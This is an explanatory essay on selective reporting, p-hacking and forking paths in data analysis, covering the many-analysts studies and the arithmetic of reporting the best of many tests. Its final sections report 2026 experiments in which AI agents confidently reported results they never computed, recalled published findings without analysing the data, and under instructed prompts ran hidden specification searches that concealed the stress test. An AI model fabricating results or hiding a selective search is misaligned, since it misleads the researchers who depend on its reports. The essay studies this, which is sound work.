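# Cheap AI analyses and the risk of selecting the result that persuades

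## How one dataset can support many results

Selective reporting means choosing which results of a data analysis to report based on what they show. It is possible because there is usually more than one reasonable way to answer a question with a given dataset. Analysts have to decide which records to keep, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit, and competent analysts decide differently. Economists and statisticians have written about the problem for decades, but it has become more pressing now that AI agents can write and run an analysis in minutes, because someone can run thousands of analyses and pick the most convincing one.

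A study of football referees shows how much the choices matter. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked them whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The records covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees who had officiated their matches during their careers. Two raters who did not know the research question had scored the players' skin tone from photographs. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency to give dark-skinned players more red cards, and the other nine did not.

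### What the 29 teams disagreed about

Each answer came from a specification, which is one complete set of analytic choices (sample, variables, controls, model, test) that turns a dataset into a result. Every team took into account the number of games a player had played under a given referee. Team 8 adjusted only for this number and fitted a regression designed for counts. Team 1 adjusted for seven more variables and used linear and logistic regression. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

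A specification's estimate is the number it produces for the quantity of interest. Here the estimates were odds ratios, which compare the odds of a red card at the darkest end of the skin-tone scale with the odds at the lightest. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Team 8 estimated 1.39, or 39% higher odds, and Team 1 estimated 1.18. Overall, the estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31.

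Most researchers use a significance test to decide whether an estimate is evidence of a real effect. The test starts from a null hypothesis, in this case that skin tone makes no difference to red cards. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, for a test fixed in advance. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid test will still produce a significant result, called a false positive, in 5% of datasets.

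Even specialists' writing can misstate this definition. Gelman (2014), in *I didn't say that! Part 2*, reported with some embarrassment that a magazine article under his own name described the p-value as the probability that a result is due to random variation. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, not the probability that there is no effect. The words "fixed in advance" in the definition matter just as much, and most of the problems described below come from ignoring them.

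The split of 20 against 9 somewhat overstates the disagreement. Team 10's estimate was tiny, 1.03, but it counted as significant because its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data under that specification) was narrow, from 1.01 to 1.05. Team 1's larger estimate of 1.18 was not significant because its interval, 0.95 to 1.41, included 1. The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, were extremely imprecise, and the other 27 all lay between 0.89 and 1.71. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Taken together, the data suggest a modest association, but a reader who saw only one of the 29 reports could have concluded that there was clear evidence or no evidence, depending on the report.

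It would be convenient if the outlying answers came from the weaker analysts. Silberzahn and colleagues looked for this in several ways and mostly failed to find it:

- **Expertise.** They divided the teams by statistical qualifications. In the more expert group 78% of teams found a significant effect, against 68% in the other, and the estimates were about equally spread in both.
- **Peer review.** Each team received comments on its plan from about five other teams, who could not see its results, and could then revise. Plans that reviewers trusted more led to a median estimate of 1.31, and plans they trusted less to 1.28.
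- **Prior belief.** What team leaders expected before they had the data did not significantly predict what they found. Their beliefs after the analysis did correlate with their estimates, which looks more like people learning from their results than like people finding what they wanted.

With only 29 teams, these comparisons could miss a moderate relationship. Still, they support treating most of the analyses as defensible, meaning that a competent reviewer who saw any one of them alone would find it reasonable.

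Some of the spread probably reflects different readings of the question. A team that adjusts for almost nothing measures the raw gap in red cards between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned players, while a team that adjusts for playing position comes closer to measuring whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently. Both are fair readings of the organisers' question. The teams also had a more technical disagreement about whether to adjust for club and league, because the dataset recorded these only at the time of collection, although the red cards came from whole careers. The organisers asked the ten teams that had adjusted for these variables to rerun their models without them, and let each team choose which version to keep.

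Breznau and colleagues (2022) organised a larger exercise than the referee study, in which 73 teams analysed the same data on immigration and public support for social policy. Those teams also disagreed widely. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites both studies as evidence that human analysts vary.

### Specification search, p-hacking and forking paths

The football teams had little reason to prefer one answer, because they knew that other analysts would see their work and that publication did not depend on a significant result. The situation changes when one analyst can produce many of these results and choose among them. People often use three terms for this interchangeably, though the terms differ in what the analyst does and intends.

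Specification search, the broadest of the three, means trying many specifications and choosing among them after seeing their results. The economist Edward Leamer made it a central topic in econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates relationships from data. His paper *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983) opens with the image econometricians liked to project, of an agricultural experimenter who assigns fertiliser to plots at random and compares the yields. Leamer called this image "grossly misleading". Random assignment leaves fairly little to argue about, because the difference between the two groups of plots is the answer. An economist working with non-randomised data has to choose the controls, and can see how each choice changes the result. According to a post on the economics website Econlib (2007), Leamer's 1978 book *Specification Searches* argued that the theory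 of significance testing assumes a model is tested against the data once, while practising econometricians try several specifications and report the one they like best. The reported standard errors, which express the uncertainty of an estimate, are then too small, and the claims of significance too strong.

Analysts may search through specifications for a better-fitting model or a more plausible sign on a coefficient. In p-hacking, they search for a p-value below the accepted threshold and leave out the failed attempts. This is possible because researchers decide during a study whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare, which measures to combine and which controls to add. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called these decisions researcher degrees of freedom. To show how much such decisions can vary, they looked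 at how outliers were treated in reaction-time experiments. In about 30 articles from one journal, they found researchers discarding responses as too slow if they took longer than 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 or 5,000 milliseconds, or if they fell in the slowest 2.5% or 10%. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the desired result.

Simmons and colleagues used real participants and legitimate statistical methods to support an impossible claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and asked for their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After adjusting for father's age, they found that the students who had heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). In simulations with no real effect, combining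 four common forms of flexibility in data collection and analysis produced a statistically significant result 61% of the time.

Simmons and colleagues blamed p-hacking on ambiguity about the right decision combined with a wish for a significant result, and did not think most p-hackers were dishonest. They cited a large psychological literature on how readily people reach conclusions that suit them. A p-hacker may therefore sincerely believe in every choice. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that each decision may be justifiable on its own, but choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result is not, and few editors would accept a paper whose authors admitted to doing this.

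Forking paths are harder to see, because they require neither a wish for significance nor a second analysis. The term covers analytic choices that would have gone differently had the data looked different, even if the researcher ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, made the idea precise by setting out four procedures. Write *y* for the data, *T* for the test statistic and *φ* for the whole set of analytic choices:

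1. A single test with no choices to make, *T(y)*.
2. A test picked from many possible ones before the data are seen, *T(y; φ)*.
3. One test, picked in the light of the data, *T(y; φ(y))*.
4. Many tests, of which the researcher reports the best, *T(y; φ_best(y))*. This is what people usually mean by "fishing".

Gelman and Loken believe that researchers typically run only one test but choose it in light of the data. When critics point this out, the researchers think they are being accused of fishing. They reply, truthfully, that they ran only one test, as if that meant they had chosen it before seeing the data.

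Running only one test does not protect against a false positive if the researcher chose that test after looking at the data. Suppose a treatment has no effect on anyone, and a researcher looks at the average difference among men and among women, then tests only the group where the difference is larger. The researcher computes one p-value, but with two independent groups of equal size, the chance of a false positive is close to 10% instead of 5%, about the same as if the researcher had tested both groups and reported the better result. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, uses nearly this example to answer the defence "I only did one comparison". He adds that choices made while cleaning and coding the data matter as much as the choice of test.

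In practice there are many more than two paths, because one scientific hypothesis usually corresponds to many statistical ones. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a math problem when it is about health care rather than the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, or if only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide how to divide a seven-point scale of party identification and what to do with independents. A pattern found in any of these ways would have seemed to confirm the same theory.

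They also discuss published work, including a 2013 paper by Petersen and colleagues on the link between men's upper-body strength, measured by arm circumference, and their views on economic redistribution. The reported link depended on socioeconomic status. In the American sample, it was not significant on the original scale of political attitudes, but became significant after the researchers removed two items they judged unreliable in an American setting. The researchers disclosed this in their supplementary material and gave a sensible reason. But their decision still depended on the data, so the p-value does not have its usual meaning.

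Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on a p-value has to care what the analyst would have done with different data, because a p-value is already a statement about hypothetical data. One can object that it is unfair to criticise people for hypothetical choices, and Gelman and Loken accept that doing so sounds odd, but their logic seems right. A critic can rarely prove that the researcher in a particular study would have analysed other data differently, since nobody can rerun a human researcher on different data. Gelman and Loken add that forking paths do most harm where effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy, and much less where real differences are large.

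Search, p-hacking and forking paths do not describe the football result. The organisers had specified the relationship to test, and Silberzahn and colleagues argue that the teams would have disagreed even if each had registered its plan before seeing the data. Honest disagreement of this kind produces a set of defensible results that support different conclusions. The three terms all describe ways of choosing among such results based partly on the answer they give.

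### The pressure to select

Researchers have good reason to be selective about which results they report. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used a language model to code 101,475 articles published since 2010 in 156 political science journals, after checking its coding against that of trained graduate students and expert judgements. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistical inference, 94% reported at least one non-null result in their abstracts, meaning they claimed to reject a null hypothesis. Only 1.7% reported only null results there.

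That figure means little without an estimate of how many null results there should be. Briggs and colleagues assume that three-quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true, which they consider generous. They take statistical power, the chance that a test detects an effect that is really there, to be 25%, an average from earlier work on the discipline. With the usual 5% false-positive rate, the expected share of null results among all tests is

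1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80.

If a study runs five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of a null result, all five will be null about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). From the abstracts they observed, Briggs and colleagues calculate that a study with five null results has only about a 4% chance of being published with any of them in the abstract. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, but the gap remained large under every reasonable combination they tried. Preregistered studies, whose authors had publicly recorded their plans beforehand, did somewhat better, with 6.3% reporting only null results.

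These numbers do not measure p-hacking, because Briggs and colleagues say their data cannot separate the possible causes. Authors may abandon a project when the results disappoint, search for a better specification, or report null findings in the body of the paper but not in the abstract. Editors and reviewers may also reject null papers. Briggs and colleagues cite Brodeur and colleagues (2023), who examined confidential journal submissions and found that, at submission, test statistics were already bunched in a way consistent with p-hacking, and that peer review changed this little. That suggests authors do a good part of the selecting before they submit. Authors who expect editors to be biased have an incentive to select even if the editors are not.

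### What AI changes

For most of this history, analysts' time limited how many specifications they could try. Each one meant writing code, running it and checking the output, and few people had the patience for many. The football project took 61 analysts and 20 months, including recruitment, peer review and writing, to produce 29 final analyses.

AI analysts remove most of that limit. An AI analyst is an AI agent that takes a dataset and a question, writes and runs the analysis code, and reports a conclusion. It is also cheap to use. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) put the cost of an additional correct answer at between $0.02 and $1.13, depending on the model.

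Some social scientists were using coding agents by early 2026, but most were not. Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 20% used a coding agent more than once a week (*Coding agents in the social sciences*, Anthropic, 2026). The share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% or less in public health, education and communication. Of those who used agents, 97% had AI write code to analyse quantitative data.

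The survey was not representative. Anthropic sells one of the agents, and the invitation offered access to paid accounts, which probably attracted people already interested in AI. But the question covered only command-line tools, so it missed anyone who used agents only through a desktop application. The figures are also most of a year old, and the tools have changed a good deal since.

Gunsilius and colleagues stress that an agent's result can suffer from selection even when nobody asked for a search. In their example, a researcher asks an agent how a rise in the minimum wage affected employment. The agent looks at the data, finds a larger response among teenagers than among adults, and reports a test for teenagers. It describes the test accurately and computes it correctly. But the p-value is generally not valid, because the agent used the same data to choose the group and to test it. It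 would have been valid if someone had chosen teenagers beforehand. This is the forking-paths problem, with the agent making the choices instead of the researcher. If the researcher then reads the answer, adjusts the instructions and runs the agent again, that adds human selection to the agent's own.

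## The arithmetic of reporting the best of many analyses

When an analyst runs many analyses and reports the most favourable one, its p-value understates how easily chance could have produced the result. The size of the error depends on how many analyses were run and how similar they are.

### Independent tests

Suppose there is no real effect, and an analyst runs *N* independent tests, each with probability *a* of a false positive. A single test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − *a*. Because the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, so all *N* avoid one with probability (1 − *a*)^*N*. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

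1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*.

The second column below gives this chance at the usual threshold of *a* = 0.05.

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 3.24 |

A search of this kind can produce p-values well below 0.05. If an analyst stops at the first success, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05. An analyst who runs every analysis and then picks the best gets considerably stronger results, as the third column shows. A score here is an estimate divided by its standard error. If there is no effect and the sample is reasonably large, scores follow the standard normal distribution, and a score above 1.96 has a probability of 2.5%.

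Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact formula for the average value of any ranked score. For the highest of *N* it reduces to

*N* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(*x*) is the probability of a score below *x*. Any of the *N* scores can be the highest, which accounts for the factor *N*, and the other *N* − 1 must all fall below it. For 1,000 tests the integral comes to about 3.24. A reader who took that score for the result of a single planned test would compute a two-sided p-value of about 0.001.

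With this many analyses, luck has little effect on the best score. In *Extreme values* (2019), a post on the blog of the statistical software company SAS, Rick Wicklin simulated 5,000 samples of 1,000 scores each. The highest score was below 3 in about a quarter of the samples and above 3.4 in another quarter. It was never below 2.3, so it would have passed a threshold of 1.96 in every sample.

However, the highest score grows slowly with the number of tests, *N*. Its average cannot exceed √(2 ln *N*), and Wicklin calculates that it takes about 20,000 tests to reach an average of 4 and about two million to reach 5. The average highest score from 20 tests is more than half the average from 1,000.

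Investors meet the same problem when they choose a trading strategy by its simulated performance on past prices. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated its size for the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average excess return by the variability of its returns. If ten strategies are all worthless, the best of them will on average show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.57 on one year of data. (This figure uses an approximation meant for large numbers of strategies, and a University of Washington table of exact values gives 1.54.) With five years of data, an investor who tries about 45 independent strategies with no real prospect of profit should expect the best to show a ratio of 1.

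### Analyses that share data

Specifications run on the same dataset are far from independent. If the sample contains an unusual group of people, that group affects nearly every estimate, whichever controls the analyst includes. The formula above therefore overestimates what a search through specifications can achieve.

A standard way to model this is to let every pair of scores have the same correlation, ρ. Das and Bhandari (2020), in *Observation on F.W.E.R. and F.D.R. for correlated normal*, used this set-up to study multiple testing. Each score can then be written as

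√ρ × *U* + √(1 − ρ) × *e*ᵢ,

where *U* is a chance component that all the specifications share and *e*ᵢ belongs to specification *i* alone. Both follow the standard normal distribution.

Take a correlation of 0.8, 1,000 specifications and no real effect, and suppose the analyst wants a positive result that passes a one-sided 2.5% test. Searching helps only with the part that differs between specifications. The highest of 1,000 values of *e* averages 3.24, and the model multiplies it by √0.2, or 0.447, so the search adds about 1.45 to whatever the shared component contributes. To get past 1.96, the shared component has to supply the remaining 0.51, which it does in about 28% of datasets. Allowing for variation in the highest *e* as well, the exact probability is

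1 − E[Φ((1.96 − 0.894*U*) / 0.447)^1000] ≈ 0.29.

So the search has about a 29% chance of success, compared with 2.5% for a single planned test and nearly 100% for 1,000 independent tests. That is about the same chance as 13 independent tests would give. The chance is 11% with 20 specifications and 40% with 10,000. It is also sensitive to the correlation. With 1,000 specifications, it is 67% at a correlation of 0.5 and 10% at 0.95. Real specifications will not all have the same correlation, and 0.8 is only an illustration. But the example suggests that someone searching through sampling noise alone will often find nothing to report, even after a great many attempts.

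Simmons and colleagues simulated the effect of overlapping choices in an ordinary psychology experiment. They started with two conditions of 20 observations each and no real difference between them. They then counted how many of 15,000 simulated samples gave at least one significant result when a researcher could use various kinds of flexibility.

| What the researcher may do | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 |
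|---|---|---|
| A. Test either of two outcomes correlated at 0.5, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| B. Add 10 observations per condition and test again | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| C. Adjust for gender, or test whether it changes the effect | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and report any pair, or the trend across all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| A and B | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

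The first row involves three tests. The formula would give 14.3% if they were independent, but the outcomes overlap, which lowers the rate to 9.5%. The effect of each of the four freedoms looks modest alone, but together they produce a false positive about as often as 18 independent tests would. Even at a stricter threshold of 0.01, the combination produces a false positive in more than a fifth of samples.

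Using interim results to decide when to stop collecting data produces more false positives than most researchers seem to expect. A simulated researcher who began with 10 observations per condition, tested after adding each further observation to both conditions, and stopped at a significant result or at 50 per condition got a false positive 22% of the time. Starting with 20 observations per condition reduced this to 16%. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to checking their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

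An analyst with a finished dataset cannot use this freedom, but has others that were not in the simulations, such as excluding some participants or choosing among many controls. Stefan and Schönbrodt later compiled 12 p-hacking strategies in *Big little lies* (2023) and simulated their effect on false-positive rates.

Wegener, Pek and Fabrigar (2024), in *Accumulating evidence across studies*, object that such simulations treat each study in isolation. Many articles report several studies that use the same methods, and a researcher who has to keep the same outcome and exclusions throughout has much less room to search. This is a fair point about experimental psychology, but the protection comes from fresh data, and an analyst who searches a single existing dataset has none.

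### Errors that more data does not remove

So far the only source of error has been sampling noise, meaning the accidents of which people or events ended up in the data. Specifications also differ in ways that have nothing to do with chance. It helps to write the estimate from specification *s* as

estimateₛ = θ + *b*ₛ + *e*ₛ,

where θ is the true effect, *b*ₛ is the specification's bias and *e*ₛ is noise. The noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves it. The bias is whatever error would remain with unlimited data. It may arise because the specification omits a variable that influences both cause and outcome, or because it assumes the wrong shape for a relationship. Sometimes a specification simply answers a slightly different question, as when some of the football teams adjusted for playing position and others did not.

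An analyst who reports the highest estimate selects on *b*ₛ and *e*ₛ together. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a general model of how errors pass through selection procedures, gives the size of the exaggeration. When the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high on average by the standard deviation of the whole error multiplied by the expected highest of *N* standard normal scores. For specifications with independent, normally distributed errors, the average highest estimate is therefore

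θ + *m*_N × √(τ² + σ²),

where *m*_N is the expected highest score (3.24 for 1,000), τ is the standard deviation of the biases across specifications and σ that of the noise. Arbuzov's related example of an auction shows how badly accuracy fares in such a contest. Among ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them, one with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. The same arithmetic applies to one perfectly accurate specification among ten.

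Suppose the true effect is 0.10, the biases have a standard deviation of 0.05, and an analyst reports the highest of 1,000 estimates.

| Observations | Standard deviation of noise | Average highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.26 |

More data reduces the exaggeration a good deal at first and then hardly at all. With four million observations the noise is negligible, but the reported effect is still more than two and a half times the true one. If the specifications shared some of their noise, the first figure would be lower and the last almost unchanged.

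Work on randomised experiments tends to emphasise the part of the exaggeration that goes away with larger samples. In simulations of choosing the best treatment, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that the exaggeration was largest when samples were small, noise was high and the options were nearly tied, and that it shrank as the sample grew. It can shrink this way because randomisation keeps the estimates free of confounding, whichever one the analyst selects.

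In *Examining the robustness of observational associations to model, measurement and sampling uncertainty*, Klau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) measured both kinds of variation in non-randomised data from a large American health survey. They related characteristics such as diabetes and HDL cholesterol to the risk of death, always adjusting for age and sex. Including or leaving out each of 13 other variables gave 2¹³ = 8,192 models per characteristic. They summarised the spread by dividing the 99th percentile of the hazard ratios by the 1st. They also refitted one model to 1,000 random halves of the data to measure the effect of sampling alone.

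In the real survey, sampling mattered more than the choice of model for three of the four characteristics discussed in detail. But in simulated data built to resemble the survey, with between 500 and 200,000 people, the ratio due to sampling fell towards 1 as the sample grew, while the ratio due to the choice of model was still about 1.1 or more at 200,000. This difference is modest, and experts might well reject some of the 8,192 models. For HDL cholesterol, however, different models gave significant results in opposite directions even in large samples, so a selective analyst could have reported either.

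Large samples can make this kind of selection look more convincing. Bruns and Ioannidis (2016), in *p-Curve and p-Hacking in Observational Research*, point out that even a tiny bias from an omitted variable pushes the p-value towards zero if the sample is large enough. Some methodologists look for p-hacking by checking whether a literature's significant p-values bunch just under 0.05, on the theory that very small ones are hard to get by trying many analyses. In simulations with no true effect and very small biases, Bruns and Ioannidis found that significant p-values bunched near zero when samples were large, as they do for real effects.

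Bruns and Ioannidis give a worked example using data on economic growth in 99 countries. They altered the growth figures so that malaria had an effect of exactly zero in a model that adjusted for 15 other variables. They then fitted models that included malaria and only six of the 15, which is about the usual size in that literature. There are 5,005 ways to choose the six, and they ran them all on each of 100 random subsets of countries. Malaria appeared to reduce growth significantly in 23.4% of the estimates and to increase it significantly in about 0.1%. With unbiased tests, each figure would be about 2.5%. Someone hoping to show that malaria harms growth could have done so with roughly one model in four, and could probably have found one without an AI agent.

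Checking a result on separate data does not remove the bias either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which past treatments were assigned at random, outcomes contain no noise, and the analyst evaluates the model on data not used to fit it. The model is a straight line that predicts well on average but has the wrong shape. The treatment that looks best under the model has no benefit, but its predicted benefit can be arbitrarily large.

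### What a significant result is worth after a search

A reader usually wants to know how likely a significant finding is to be true. That depends on the false-positive rate, on the power of the test and on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with. Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, calls this last quantity the prior, π, and calls the ratio of power to false-positive rate the leverage, Λ. By Bayes' theorem, the share of significant findings that are true is

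πΛ / (πΛ + 1 − π).

If 10% of hypotheses are true, power is 80% and the false-positive rate is 5%, then Λ is 16 and 64% of significant findings are true.

Pollanen then lets a researcher try *m* legitimate specifications in turn and publish the first significant result. After each null result, the researcher either publishes it, with probability *q*, or tries the next specification. If researchers never publish a null result before running out of specifications (*q* = 0), the false-positive rate becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*, the same formula as before. Power also rises, because a real effect gets more chances to show up, but it was already high, so it rises proportionally less than the false-positive rate and leverage falls. With the numbers above, the share of significant findings that are true drops from 64% to 33% with five specifications, 15% with 20 and 10% with 100.

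That 10% is the prior. As *m* grows without limit, true and false hypotheses both end in a significant result, so a significant result doesn't help distinguish them. Pollanen proves this as a limit and describes it as where the mechanism leads, not as the state of most fields. If researchers publish each null result with a probability of 10%, the share of significant findings that are true under unlimited search rises from 10% to 24%. With a probability of 50%, it rises to 51%.

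The closed formulas also assume that the specifications are independent, which makes the collapse look faster than it would be in practice. In the correlated example above, with a one-sided 2.5% test, 80% power and a 10% prior, 78% of significant findings would be true without a search and about 28% after a search through 1,000 specifications. The false-positive rate would reach 50% only after the analyst had tried about 100,000. The limit still holds, because it requires only that enough searching eventually makes a false positive certain. Pollanen's result also assumes that readers learn only whether a finding was significant. Someone who sees the full data or the size of the estimate may learn more.

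*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gives an example in which p-hacking doubles the false-positive rate from 5% to 10% but also doubles power from 20% to 40%. Leverage is 4 in both cases, so the share of significant findings that are true does not change. At least for that share, this seems a reasonable defence of mild p-hacking in a field with weak studies. It does not extend to long searches, because power cannot exceed 100%, and once it is close to that, further searching adds almost nothing but false positives.

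### Why corrections need the full count

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest standard way to adjust for multiple tests. With *N* tests, the analyst compares each p-value with *a*/*N* instead of *a*. The chance of any false positive is then at most *N* × *a*/*N* = *a*, whether or not the tests are independent. In genetics, studies that scan the genome for variants linked to a disease run about a million tests, so they use a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Pollanen credits this strict threshold with making their findings more reliable than those of earlier studies that tested a few candidate genes at 0.05.

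Geneticists can apply the correction because they know how many variants they tested. The reader of a selected analysis usually has one p-value and doesn't know *N*. If a reported p-value of 0.001 came from ten tests, the Bonferroni-adjusted value is 0.01, which is still fairly strong evidence. If it came from 50, the adjusted value is 0.05. If it was the best of 1,000 independent tests, it is about what one would expect with no effect. Bailey and colleagues similarly complain that financial analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) offers a correction for strategies selected in this way, but an investor needs to know about the other trials to use it.

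The right threshold depends on how the tests relate to one another as well as on how many were run. Das and Bhandari simulated Bonferroni's method with every null hypothesis true and found that positive correlation pushed its error rate well below the intended level. In the example with 1,000 specifications and a correlation of 0.8, a one-sided Bonferroni correction at 5% requires a score of 3.89 and produces a false positive in about 0.4% of datasets. A cutoff of about 2.94 would have kept that rate at 5%. The stricter cutoff protects against false positives but will dismiss many real effects. To choose a better one, the reader would have to estimate the correlation, which generally requires the results of the discarded specifications or the data to recreate them. Bailey and colleagues suggest using principal component analysis to estimate an effective number of independent trials, which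 also requires information on all the trials.

The number of analyses, *N*, can be hard to define. An analyst on a forking path runs one test but would have run another if the data had looked different, so even a complete log would contain only one test (*N* = 1). Adjusting a p-value for an AI agent's choices means accounting for what the agent would have done with other data, which a list of the tests it ran doesn't include.

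All of these corrections account for noise but not for specification bias. Suppose the true effect is zero in the example with four million observations. The highest of the 1,000 estimates would then average 0.16 with a standard error of 0.001, a score of about 160. Correcting for 1,000 tests raises the required score to 3.89, and correcting for a billion would raise it only to about 6.5.

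## How far AI analysts disagree and how instructions shift their conclusions

An analyst can select a favourable result only if the available analyses disagree. In 2026, several groups measured this disagreement by running AI analysts many times on the same data and question. The AI analysts often reached different conclusions, and changing their instructions could shift those conclusions. The size of the shift and the kind of instruction needed to produce it varied considerably between experiments.

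### How much the agents vary

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, carried out 4,946 runs. In each one, an agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It then cleaned the data, chose the variables and model, and wrote a report without human involvement. There were three tasks:

- **Football.** The data from Silberzahn and colleagues, with the same question about red cards and skin tone.
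- **Programming.** A randomised trial of AI coding tools, with the question of whether AI assistance makes tasks take longer.
- **Television news.** American election surveys, with the question of whether people who watch more TV news hold policy positions that fit their ideology more closely.

The agents ran on four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. In pilot runs, some agents had confidently reported results they never computed, and others had recalled the published football findings instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had another agent read the full transcript of each run and reject runs with serious faults, such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

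Even among the runs that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. The agents differed in how many control variables they used, which kind of regression they fitted, how they calculated standard errors and whether they pooled election years. They did not disagree because they were estimating different quantities, as some of the football teams had. Bertran and colleagues deliberately steered many of these runs, so the spread is wider than a neutral user would see.

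*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of variation under neutral instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each analysed the 73 human teams' immigration data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams.

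Most of these estimates were not significant. Codex's mix of results was much like the human analysts', with 23% of its estimates significantly negative and 16% significantly positive. For Claude Code, the figures were 19% and 4%. Only two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. But an average Claude Code run contained about ten significant negative estimates that someone could have selected to argue that immigration erodes support for social policy.

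Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, found less variation in a finance study. They gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions that 164 human teams had received in an earlier project, and collected 158 sets of results. The task was to test six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock-index futures. Each hypothesis was that some feature of the market had not changed over time. The table shows the estimated change in per cent a year. The spread is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

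| Feature of the market | Human median | AI median | Human spread | AI spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | −0.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Realised bid-ask spread | 0.0 | −0.2 | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3 | −3.7 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Clients' realised bid-ask spread | 0.1 | −0.8 | 27.1 | 16.2 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 120.2 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 1.0 | 248.5 | 11.5 |

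The AI results were less spread out than the human results on five of the six hypotheses, but much of the difference comes from extreme human results. In the middle half of each distribution, the AI results were clearly narrower on three hypotheses.

Huang and colleagues traced the difference to recurring choices of method. To measure a change over time, GPT-5.2 mostly fitted a straight line to the measure itself, while the human teams split more evenly between that method and averaging relative changes. GPT-5.2 almost never used daily data. It also rarely removed opening and closing periods or treated outliers, steps that a fair number of human teams took. Three older OpenAI models made similar choices.

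On three of the tasks that required most judgement (efficiency, clients' bid-ask spread and revenue), the AI median differed from the human median by about one percentage point a year. On the others, the difference was half a point or less. Huang and colleagues call these differences "AI errors", but take no position on whether the human or AI results were right. Their results are a reason not to treat agreement between repeated runs of one model as confirmation, since the runs can agree because they share a tendency.

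### Asking for a supportive result

Bertran and colleagues compared five sets of instructions. The standard version asked for a rigorous analysis. A sceptical version added to these instructions that the agent suspected the hypothesis was false, and a positive version added that the agent was already convinced it was true.

The two confirmation-seeking versions replaced the standard instructions entirely. They described the task as a stress test of how strongly the data could be made to support the hypothesis, and asked for "an exhaustive specification search". They recommended one-sided tests, ruled out checks on held-back data, and told the agent to present the most supportive defensible specification as its main result. The stronger version also told the agent not to mention the stress test in its report, and stated in capital letters that the agent had to maximise the evidence and that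 the user did not care how.

Runs supported the hypothesis more often under the strongest version of the instructions than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for the programming trial. Results differed modestly between the sceptical and positive versions.

The auditor caught some of this, rejecting 53% and 57% of runs under the two confirmation-seeking versions, compared with 21% to 23% under the standard, sceptical and positive instructions. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap without closing it. For one of the Qwen models, the auditor rejected more than four-fifths of the confirmation-seeking runs, so the ones that passed are probably not typical.

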